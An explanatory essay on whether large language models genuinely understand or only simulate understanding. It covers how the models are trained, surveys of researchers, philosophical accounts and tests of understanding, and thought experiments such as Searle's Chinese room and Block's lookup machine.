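# Can Language Models Understand, or Only Simulate Understanding?

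## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them for translations, diagnoses and computer code, and the replies often read as if someone who understood the subject had written them. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models understand or only simulate understanding, producing its outward signs without having it.

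The disagreement is partly about language models and partly about what "understand" means. A survey of the debate by Millière and a co-author (2026) traces the disagreement to old philosophical differences over what language and cognition are.

### How a language model works

A model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In these layers, a mechanism called attention lets earlier tokens change the vectors of later ones. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network returns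 a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and checks the network's probabilities against the token that came next. It computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If *p* was one half, the loss is 0.69; if *p* was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The program then shifts the network's numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this a great many times. The network learns grammar and geography, which nobody writes into it, only so far as they improve its predictions.

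Pretraining yields a model that continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on human ratings of its own responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train reasoning models further on tasks with checkable answers, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct results. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that feedback training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a thin filter on top of them. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of pretraining and of the form the output takes, but it leaves out what the later stages reward.

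Finally, developers can wrap the model in software that treats some of its outputs as actions, such as searching the web, querying a database or running code. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next output. A system that chooses actions towards a goal in this way, over many steps, is called an agent. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so any new information the agent gains is kept in its input text or in outside storage.

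Some critics argue that a network with such a simple training objective cannot contain anything as complicated as understanding. Keller and Eisenmann reply with a comparison to evolution, whose objectives are just as simple, survival and reproduction, but which produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The comparison refutes the critics' argument by showing that a simple objective can require complicated means, but it leaves open whether any given model has acquired understanding while learning to predict better.

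### An even split over an undefined word

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) cited the result as a sign of how starkly the field had divided, and gave the number of respondents as 480. That many people completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-written at least two recent papers in the field.

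Mitchell and Krakauer described the two camps of the time. One held that the networks truly understood language and could reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. The other held that the networks had learned the form of language from text, but not its meaning. On this view, a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle, and people who credit a chatbot with understanding have fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s program that fooled users into thinking it understood them.

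The survey is dated. Its respondents had models such as GPT-3 in mind, and the question was about what a text-only model might one day do. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, a gap that differences in knowledge of the technology are unlikely to explain. Overall agreement rose to 67% for models that also take in images or other data.

The wording is a likelier source of disagreement. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the meaning they thought the field should adopt. Two researchers could therefore expect the same behaviour from a model and still give opposite answers. Results also varied in later surveys that used other terms. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models currently "know" anything, and 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said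 yes. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields, 29% of whom regarded current systems as "intelligent". The questions and the groups differ too much for the three surveys to show a trend.

### Kinds of understanding

Philosophers distinguish several things that people treat as the same in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can know that it is raining just by looking out of the window, while having no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Such knowledge can come in isolated pieces, but understanding why something is so requires connecting it to something else. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled, for example, connects the spill to the knee that knocked the table.

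Understanding a subject is broader still. Philosophers call it objectual understanding because the verb takes an object, as in understanding the presidency or politics. These examples come from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig and are quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Objectual understanding comes in degrees. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, the degree depends on how well a person can use a theory of the subject, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified the person is in holding it.

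Understanding a language may be different in kind from all of these. In *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, Longworth (2010) examines the natural idea that understanding an utterance is simply knowing what the speaker said, and sets out several rival models to discourage adopting that idea too early. Whatever the right account, a person can follow every sentence of a lecture on quantum mechanics without understanding quantum mechanics, and the same could be true of a language model.

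None of these is the same as a feeling of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that this feeling, the "aha!" moment, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often feel that they understand events they have misunderstood.

### System, target and relation

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) turn these distinctions into a framework for machines. They treat understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T, so every claim about understanding has the form "S understands T". How clear such a claim is depends on how clearly it specifies the system, the target and what "understands" means.

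The system can be a whole class of models ("do language models understand English?"), one particular trained model, a trained model with access to tools or human prompts, or a combination such as a person and a model working as a unit. The target can be word meanings, a branch of physics, or a person. Chen and colleagues distinguish two main accounts of the relation. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists in what the system has inside it, such as a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the system uses to produce its answers. On an *ability-based* account, it consists in what the system can do.

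They show the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on a test made up largely of times that are in the table, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION only 76%. A scientist who takes test scores to *constitute* understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who takes them only as *evidence* of something inside the program can pick EQUATION, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance).

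An ability-based account can support the same verdict for a different reason. Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries for one second and two seconds, and the test is for one and a half. EQUATION returns about 11 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. A defender of the account can therefore say that the ability that counts is success on new cases. This requirement weakens the complaint that ability-based accounts reward memorisation, and most AI researchers test for something like this in practice.

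Each account has a weakness. A system may have an internal representation that it doesn't use. Nobody would say that a student who keeps misapplying Newton's law understands it, even if a scan found the law encoded in the student's brain. Performance can only be tested on a finite number of cases, and a system can do well on a familiar test using methods that fail elsewhere. The best-known objection to ability-based accounts is the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook.

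One can add further requirements to either account. One requirement concerns history, or etiology. The representation or ability must have come about through the right connection to the target. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands only the first Alex is relying on its history, since its internal state would be the same whichever Alex it had met. Grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, often enters the debate as a requirement of this sort. Another possible requirement is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which seems out of place for understanding falling objects but more plausible for understanding grief.

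Chen and colleagues do not say which account is right, and they allow that "understanding" may have several legitimate senses. This limits their framework, which can show two people that they mean different things by the word but cannot help either decide what to think. Lin, by contrast, holds that current models have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have.

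### One medical answer, several verdicts

Suppose someone with a stomach ulcer asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The model answers that it is not, because ibuprofen reduces the body's production of prostaglandins, which protect the stomach lining. The model also suggests asking a doctor about paracetamol.

If the target is the question itself, the reply is good evidence of understanding, because it fits what the person asked. If the target is why ibuprofen is risky, the evidence is weaker, because the explanation appears in many textbooks and the model may have done little more than repeat it. It would help to ask what changes if the patient also takes misoprostol, a drug that acts in place of the missing prostaglandins. If the target is pharmacology, one answer is almost no evidence. If the target is the patient, the model has only one sentence of information about them.

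Changing the system matters as much, and there is evidence for this from trials. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A second trial used the same cases and model but a new procedure, in which the doctor and the model each assessed the case independently and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for conventional resources. The answer to "Does the AI understand these cases?" could differ for the model alone, for a doctor who consults it, and for the two as a unit.

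Even with the system and the target fixed, the question changes with the relation that counts as understanding. On an ability-based account, researchers would test whether the model understands the danger of ibuprofen by asking it more questions, about other drugs and other patients. On a model-based account, they would look inside the network for a representation that links the drug to the stomach lining, and check that the answer depends on it. Someone who requires the right history will ask whether the model's word "ulcer" connects to actual ulcers, and may or may not accept a connection through the people who wrote its training text. Someone who requires experience will object that the model has never had a stomach ache, which hardly matters for the pharmacology but might matter for understanding what the patient is going through.

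### When a simulation is the real thing

A common objection is that a computer could at best simulate understanding, no matter what it did. Lee (2002), in *Simulation vs. The Real Thing*, quotes the best-known version, in which Searle observes that a simulated fire burns nothing down and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. Others make the same point with a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. The comparison is still used. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, davidpreichert finds it in the neuroscientist Anil Seth's case against AI consciousness.

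The distinction between simulating something and doing it works for storms because a storm has to contain water. A discussion on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, *dancing pixies* (2009), objects that this choice of example begs the question, since the material is essential to rain but may not be essential to a mind. The distinction is harder to draw in other cases. If a computer simulates an old pocket calculator and the simulated calculator adds 17 and 25 to get 42, the computer really has added the two numbers. A later post on Conscious Entities (2014) makes the same point with a flight to Paris. Simulating the flight takes nobody to Paris, but the route the program calculates is the actual route.

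Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* describes two senses of "simulation" distinguished by the philosopher Jack Copeland. A simulation in the first sense lacks essential features of the original, as a glass diamond does. A simulation in the second sense is exactly like the original except that it came about in an unusual way, so a diamond grown in a laboratory is both a simulation in this sense and a real diamond.

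In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a general test for whether a computer can have a property or only simulate it. A property passes if it survives any change to a system's materials, size or location that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among the system's parts. Chalmers calls such a property an organisational invariant, and a computer that reproduces the pattern really has the property. Digestion fails the test because metal parts with the same pattern of interaction would not break down food. Chalmers argues that most mental properties pass, including conscious experience, but grants that the claim is controversial. Knowledge is a partial exception because it also depends on facts about the outside world.

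If that is right, "it is only a simulation" does not by itself refute machine understanding. But Chalmers has in mind a computer that copies the causal organisation of a mind, whereas developers train language models on what people have written, so his argument does not automatically extend to them. A printed table of sums also gives 42 for 17 plus 25, but it does so without adding. Whether a language model is more like the calculator or the table depends on the model and the task.

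### Five criteria

It remains to say what a system must do, or be, for the relation to hold. Five proposals matter most.

- **Prediction:** a system understands something if it can correctly anticipate how that thing will behave, including in cases it has not met before.
- **Explanation:** it understands if it can give the reasons why things are as they are.
- **Control:** it understands if it can act on a situation so as to bring about a chosen result.
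- **Invention:** it understands if it can use what it knows to produce something new that works or is true.
- **Ownership:** it understands only if the knowledge is its own, which might mean that it stands behind what it asserts, or that it is aware of knowing it.

The first four are abilities that people can test for, although a success may have more than one explanation. Ownership is harder to classify, because a system could conceivably pass every test of the other four and still lack it, and people disagree about whether such a system would be missing anything.

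## Definitions of understanding by what it enables

Several definitions of understanding start from what it enables. One, written for machines, comes from Kristinn Thórisson's research group at Reykjavik University. *Evaluating Understanding*, a 2017 paper by Bieger and Thórisson, proposes four tests of whether a system understands something. The system should be able to predict it, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it, and create or re-create it.

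### The model behind the tests

The tests are based on a theory published the year before. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) defines a phenomenon as any part of the world that someone picks out, with its elements and their relations. Inward relations hold between the phenomenon's own elements, and outward relations connect it to everything else. In a clock, the inward relations are between the gears and the hands, and one outward relation is between the position of the hands and the time of day. A child who can tell the time may know nothing about the gears, and someone could in principle learn how the gears work without knowing what the clock is for.

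An agent understands a phenomenon through its models of it, information structures that it can use to explain, predict, plan with and re-create the phenomenon. How well it understands depends on how completely and accurately the models represent the phenomenon's elements and relations, so understanding comes in degrees. Bieger and Thórisson call understanding perfect when the models capture every relation, but they don't expect models to capture all of a complex phenomenon's relations to other things, because there may be far too many.

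This is a model-based account, since it places understanding in the models and treats the four abilities as evidence of it. But the account also depends on abilities, because the theory defines a model partly by what an agent can do with it.

### What each test demands

Bieger and Thórisson illustrate the tests with a small electronic circuit that adds three binary digits. It consists of logic gates, and some of its connections delay the signal. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

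In a prediction test, the tester tells the system the state of some parts of the circuit at certain times and asks about other parts or other times. The tester can ask for effects given their causes, such as a gate's output given its inputs, or for causes given their effects. If an AND gate outputs 1, both inputs must have been 1, but if an OR gate outputs 1, three combinations of inputs are possible, and even a system that understands the gate perfectly cannot tell which one occurred. The tester also has to find out whether a wrong answer comes from a poor model of the circuit or from poor reasoning with a good one.

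Goal achievement, the criterion of control, requires the system to bring about a chosen state. In one task, it must set an output to 1 before a deadline while keeping another point in the circuit at 0 throughout. It can set two of the inputs but can only observe the third. It must work backwards from the goal to the signals needed, and allow for the delays. Thórisson and colleagues accept a workable plan instead of the action itself, since an agent could understand a car well but be unable to turn the wheel.

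To explain something, the system must pick out the causes that matter, not just list everything it knows. Suppose one input of an AND gate has long been 1, and the output changes to 1 when the other input does. The output needs both inputs, but a good explanation names the one that changed. The tester should also ask follow-up questions at different levels of detail, which can show whether the answers are memorised. Another method is to change the situation. Someone who understands tennis and microgravity should be able to say something sensible about tennis in microgravity.

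Finally, re-creation means producing the phenomenon again, often from other materials. A system that understands logic gates should be able to build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates, by inverting both inputs, feeding them into the AND gate and inverting the result. For things nobody can build, such as the solar system, it can instead produce a model that explains every aspect.

Re-creating a design is a less demanding test than inventing one, because an invention has to be new. The OR gate made from AND and NOT gates is a textbook design, so a system can pass by rediscovering it or by remembering it. But failing to invent is weak evidence of a lack of understanding, since many physics teachers understand mechanics thoroughly and have never added anything to it.

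### Why no single test is enough

Thórisson and colleagues regard prediction as the crudest evidence of understanding, because correlations are often enough for it. Someone who has noticed that a falling barometer precedes storms can forecast a storm, but cannot prevent one by holding the needle up. Achieving goals usually requires knowing what causes what, though people can fix a frozen computer by restarting it without knowing what went wrong. They consider explanation stronger evidence and re-creation perhaps the strongest, because gaps in the model used to make a product show up in the product. They still recommend all four tests, since evaluators who use only some of them may credit a system with understanding it lacks or overlook understanding it has.

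An agent can also complete a task by following instructions it does not understand, as Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) point out in *Do Machines Understand?*, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. Bieger and Thórisson nevertheless thought it unlikely that a system without understanding could pass all four kinds of test. That was reasonable in 2017, when, as they noted, almost no AI system could explain anything. It is a less safe assumption for language models, whose training text contains predictions, plans, explanations and designs for most familiar phenomena. A model might pass all four tests on logic gates by drawing on the same textbooks, so unfamiliar variations, like the tennis question, are much more informative.

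Thórisson and Kremelberg compare two systems that are identical except that only one can extend its knowledge and understanding by itself. They argue that if such learning is central to understanding, the other system does not understand. Language models may not meet this requirement, because their weights normally stay fixed during use. The requirement seems too strict for understanding a particular thing, since a person who loses the ability to form new memories can still understand the arithmetic they learned at school. Bieger and Thórisson treat the ability to acquire understanding separately. A tester can measure it by testing a system twice and comparing the results.

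### Understanding why, and theories that scientists can use

The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities involved in understanding why something is so. In a standard example, a father tells his young daughter that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. She now knows why it burned down, but she cannot say how wiring starts a fire or what would have prevented this one. In Hills's terms, she lacks "cognitive control" over the fact and the reason for it. Someone who has it can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also infer the fact from the reason and supply the reason when given the fact, including in similar cases, such as a fire in a neighbour's barn.

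Hills's cognitive control is a command of ideas. It doesn't require a person to physically manipulate anything, so it differs from the criterion of control despite its name. Her list corresponds to the tests of explanation and prediction, but usefully adds that the person must be able to handle new cases of the same kind.

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, reports considerable agreement among philosophers of knowledge that abilities like these constitute understanding why. Many conclude that understanding is a kind of know-how. Sullivan agrees about the abilities but rejects that conclusion, because she thinks people already use abilities of the same kind in ordinary knowledge of facts. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, finds Hills's list too narrow for moral matters, partly because it doesn't explain why first-hand experience is important. If that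 is right, a language model might have every ability on the list and still understand betrayal less well than someone whose friend has betrayed them. But experience could also be just the way people learn to judge betrayal well, in which case a language model might learn to do so in another way.

The philosopher Henk de Regt defines understanding specifically for science. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he argued that understanding a phenomenon consists in the ability to use a theory to predict how it behaves. To do that, scientists need a theory that is intelligible to them. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means they must be able to recognise the theory's characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without doing the exact calculation. A physicist knows, for instance, that gas in a sealed container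 will press harder on the walls when heated, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can get the right pressure only by putting numbers into a formula does not meet the criterion. Prediction in de Regt's sense is therefore much more demanding than the crude kind that correlations can support.

De Regt and Dieks (2005) argue in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* that which theories are intelligible depends on scientists' skills and on the period. The Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin held that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it, but quantum theory later made that standard untenable. Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's theory of gravitation but found attraction across empty space absurd, whereas later physicists reasoned with it easily. By the same logic, a theory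 that no human finds intelligible might be intelligible to a machine with different skills.

De Regt does not require the theory to be true, because scientists often gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. Thórisson's group makes accuracy part of the definition. Chen and colleagues describe a similar dispute in philosophy over idealisations such as the frictionless plane. Those who think understanding must be accurate reply that an idealisation helps only through what it gets right.

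### Feynman and Piaget on making

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his last blackboard at the California Institute of Technology, before his death in 1988. According to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, synthetic biologists quote this line of his most often. They can take it literally because they engineer living things. Bieger and Thórisson point out that Feynman wanted to understand the universe but did not build one; he created models of it. Another line on the same blackboard, "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved", also suggests that he had re-creation in mind, since it refers to solutions that somebody has already found.

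The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's maxim "To understand is to invent," recorded by Today in Science History, sounds stricter, but his writings on education give "invent" a milder sense. Munari (2009), in *Jean Piaget (1896-1980)*, quotes his view that "a truth learnt is only a half-truth" until the pupil has reconstructed and rediscovered it. For example, a child can work out why the area of a triangle is half the base times the height without adding anything new to mathematics.

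Piaget's inventions thus need to be new only to the learner, which makes them re-creations in Thórisson's terms. A teacher usually knows whether a child's class has already covered a formula, but it is hard to tell whether a language model has rediscovered a result or reproduced it from its training text. A result that is new to everyone avoids this problem, so invention in that sense is a more useful criterion for machines than for schoolchildren.

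### The tides under all four tests

Suppose three people each know something about the tides at a port. A visitor has a table of the times and heights of this year's high and low tides. A pilot has guided ships in and out for thirty years. A physicist knows Newton's theory of gravitation but has never been to the port.

The visitor can predict the tides very well for any day this year but cannot predict next year's. The pilot is less precise on calm days but can allow for the weather, which the table leaves out. Low air pressure and an onshore wind both raise the water. The physicist can derive the general pattern. The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side, which stretches the oceans into two bulges. As the Earth turns, many coasts get two high tides in about 24 hours and 50 minutes, the time the Moon takes to return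 to the same place in the sky.

The Moon's pull differs between the Earth's surface and its centre by about 2*GMr*/*d*³, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Moon's mass, *r* the Earth's radius and *d* the distance to the Moon. The same formula works for the Sun, which has 27 million times the Moon's mass but is about 390 times as far away. Dividing 27 million by 390³ gives 0.46, so the Sun's effect is a little under half the Moon's. The two effects reinforce each other around new and full moon, when the tides are largest. But the theory alone does not give the time or height of tomorrow's high water at the port, because these depend on the coastline and the sea floor. If they were ranked only by prediction, the visitor would probably come first and the physicist last.

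The ranking changes with the goal. The pilot is the best at bringing a deep ship over a sandbar, though the visitor can pick a time from the table. But suppose the town wants to build a barrage, a dam across the estuary that generates power from the tides. The barrage would change the shape of the basin and therefore the tides, so the table and the pilot's thirty years of experience would no longer be reliable. The physicist could estimate the effect, given a survey of the sea floor and a theory of how water moves.

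When asked to explain today's unusually high water, the visitor can only point to the table. The pilot correctly says that there was a full moon two days ago, but cannot say why the Moon matters or why there are two tides a day. The physicist can answer both questions, and can also say what would happen if things were different. If the Moon were twice as far away, for instance, *d*³ would be eight times as large and the Moon's effect an eighth of what it is. The Sun would then have the larger effect, and high water would come at roughly the same clock time every day. Chen and colleagues report the philosopher James Woodward's view that talk of "grasping" something ultimately refers to this ability to say what would happen if things were different.

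The physicist again does best at re-creation, and could model the tides of an imaginary planet with two moons. The visitor cannot produce next year's tide table, and the pilot could produce only a rough one for this port. But Kelvin's own work on tides shows that re-creation can be weaker evidence than it seems. In the 1870s he designed a machine whose pulleys added the separate rhythms of a port's tide and drew the resulting curve. The periods of the rhythms came from astronomy and their sizes from past measurements at the port. The machine reproduced the rise and fall of the water very well, although no part of it represented water or gravity.

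It is reasonable to say that a physicist understands why there are tides and a harbour pilot understands the local harbour, while a visitor with a tide table merely has good information. A language model can sound like any of the three because its training text includes tide tables, sailing guides and physics textbooks. A tester would learn more about the model by asking how an unbuilt barrage would affect the tides than by asking about today's high water.

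### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself

The main objection to all these definitions is that an ability is a sign of understanding, not understanding itself. Thórisson and Kremelberg hold that a person can understand something while doing nothing. Defays (2026) applies the point to language models in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that when a system behaves as if it understands, this does not settle whether it does, because very different internal processes can produce the same output.

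Another argument against equating understanding with success is that we use understanding to explain success. People say that the pilot brings ships in safely because she understands the channel. If her understanding were just her success, this would mean that she succeeds because she succeeds. Thórisson and colleagues argue similarly that if "understanding" were only a label for effective behaviour, AI researchers could ignore it. They think it deserves study because it is a property that affects what a system can do and how its knowledge grows.

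People who identify understanding with abilities can answer both points, because an ability is more than a performance. The pilot keeps her ability when she is asleep. And saying that she brought this ship in because she can bring ships in under all sorts of conditions is informative, since it rules out luck.

People who define understanding by abilities can ask what a system would still lack if its abilities were broad enough. Suppose it could predict the tides at any port from a survey, plan a tidal barrage, correct a bad explanation, answer any question about what would happen if things were different, and build a working model of the tides on a planet nobody had described before. It is hard to see how a system of limited size could handle so many new cases unless something inside it tracked how tides depend on the Moon, the Sun and the coast. It might still lack the subjective experience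 of understanding, which, Defays reports, David Chalmers separates from being able to explain a thing and being able to use it. People who define understanding by abilities can grant that the system lacks this experience and deny that it matters for understanding tides. They can say the same about responsibility for one's claims, which some philosophers also require.

The reply is convincing for the tides but less so for grief or betrayal. It also depends heavily on the words "broad enough". Any real test is finite, and Chen and colleagues note that a test becomes poor evidence once developers optimise a system to pass it. So even someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities has to treat a test score as evidence of an ability wider than the test. In practice, the two sides can often agree on how much evidence a given result provides. They disagree about an imaginary system that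 has the whole range of abilities but contains nothing resembling a model, such as a table large enough to hold an answer to every question.

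## Thought experiments against judging by performance

Several thought experiments describe systems that perform well but, according to the people who devised the experiments, understand nothing. The best known is the Chinese room. Another involves a table that holds an answer to every question.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a type of program, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could work out that he did not eat it, although the story leaves this out.

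Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules for handing back certain symbols in response to others. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. With good enough rules and some practice, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories.

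Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese. In his terms, the program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (meaning). The argument doesn't depend on the kind of program. A language model's program consists of arithmetic, which a person could do on paper without learning any Chinese. For a model with a trillion weights, a single token would take more than 30,000 years at one multiplication per second.

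Searle had tried the story out on AI researchers, and he answered their replies in his article. The systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, says that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he compared the case to Jekyll and Hyde, two characters who share one body. In his view, the process the man carries out in his head (Jekyll) understands Chinese even though the man following the rules (Hyde) doesn't, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

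Searle finds this absurd. He says the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But his opponents dispute that the Chinese part knows only this. The man's ignorance is poor evidence against them, because people are unaware of most of what goes on in their own brains. Searle's stronger objection is that his opponents have no reason to credit the system with understanding except that its answers are good.

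In the robot reply, researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle points out that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself and his room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but to him they are all just symbols. He gives a similar answer to a proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. A man could do that by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

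Searle says the pipes lack the brain's causal power to produce understanding. He accepts that some machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he thinks Martians with a different chemistry might also understand things. But he doesn't say what this power is or how anyone could detect it, so his argument gives no way to check whether a particular computer has it.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* raises a different objection, that language models are unlike the room. The rulebook links one meaningless string to another, whereas a model gives each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". The essay considers this a kind of semantics and concludes that it defeats the argument. But the positions are lists of numbers, and the man could look them up and multiply them without learning what a shoe is. If his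 ignorance was a good reason to deny understanding in 1980, it still is. The argument's real weakness is the inference that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, and that was already a weakness when the program was a rulebook.

The Chinese room shows that someone can carry out every step of a program without understanding what its symbols mean, so good answers do not logically guarantee understanding in whoever or whatever carries out the steps. It leaves open the possibility that some systems that run programs do understand.

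### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that works much more simply than Searle's rulebook. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.

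Block's machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. He compares the machine with a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, so if it isn't intelligent, the definition is wrong, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies. Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign is that a machine with fixed recordings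 can't discuss today's news. Block had already considered this and answered that the programmers could have the machine imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for years.

Nobody could build the machine, because its table would need too many entries. With an alphabet of 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷³⁸, possible exchanges of just 500 characters. Most of these would be gibberish. But even if good sense left only two options on average for each character, there would still be 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, exchanges, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block put the number for an hour's conversation at 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

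He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition. If someone defines a triangle as a shape with three equal sides, one imaginary triangle with unequal sides proves them wrong. The machine is a much weaker objection to using performance as evidence, because a judge in the real world can rule it out.

A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores about 10¹³ bits, so it cannot contain anything like the table. If it replies sensibly to all sorts of 500-character messages that nobody has written before, it must use a method that covers many cases at once. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) similarly argues that models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to find a way to guess the missing words, and that such guessing requires semantics.

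The first half of the argument is convincing, but a compact program need not understand anything. Eliza, a 1960s program that played a psychiatrist, had about two hundred lines of code and mostly answered words like "father" with stock questions. Block also imagined a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with a set of such tricks. He thought it might do as well as most people, who misread sentences and get bored. Size alone does not rule out such a hybrid, and we could distinguish it from a system with a general method only by asking unfamiliar questions.

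Some AI researchers would add a condition to the definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, and a huge table does not meet that condition. Block answered that adding this condition concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. He was right, but this makes little difference to how people should test real machines.

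### The dictionary and the octopus

Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each meaningless symbol they look up leads only to more meaningless symbols, so they never learn what any of them means. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used this case to ask how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, rather than have meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He thought people could decipher ancient languages only because they already had a language and experience of the world.

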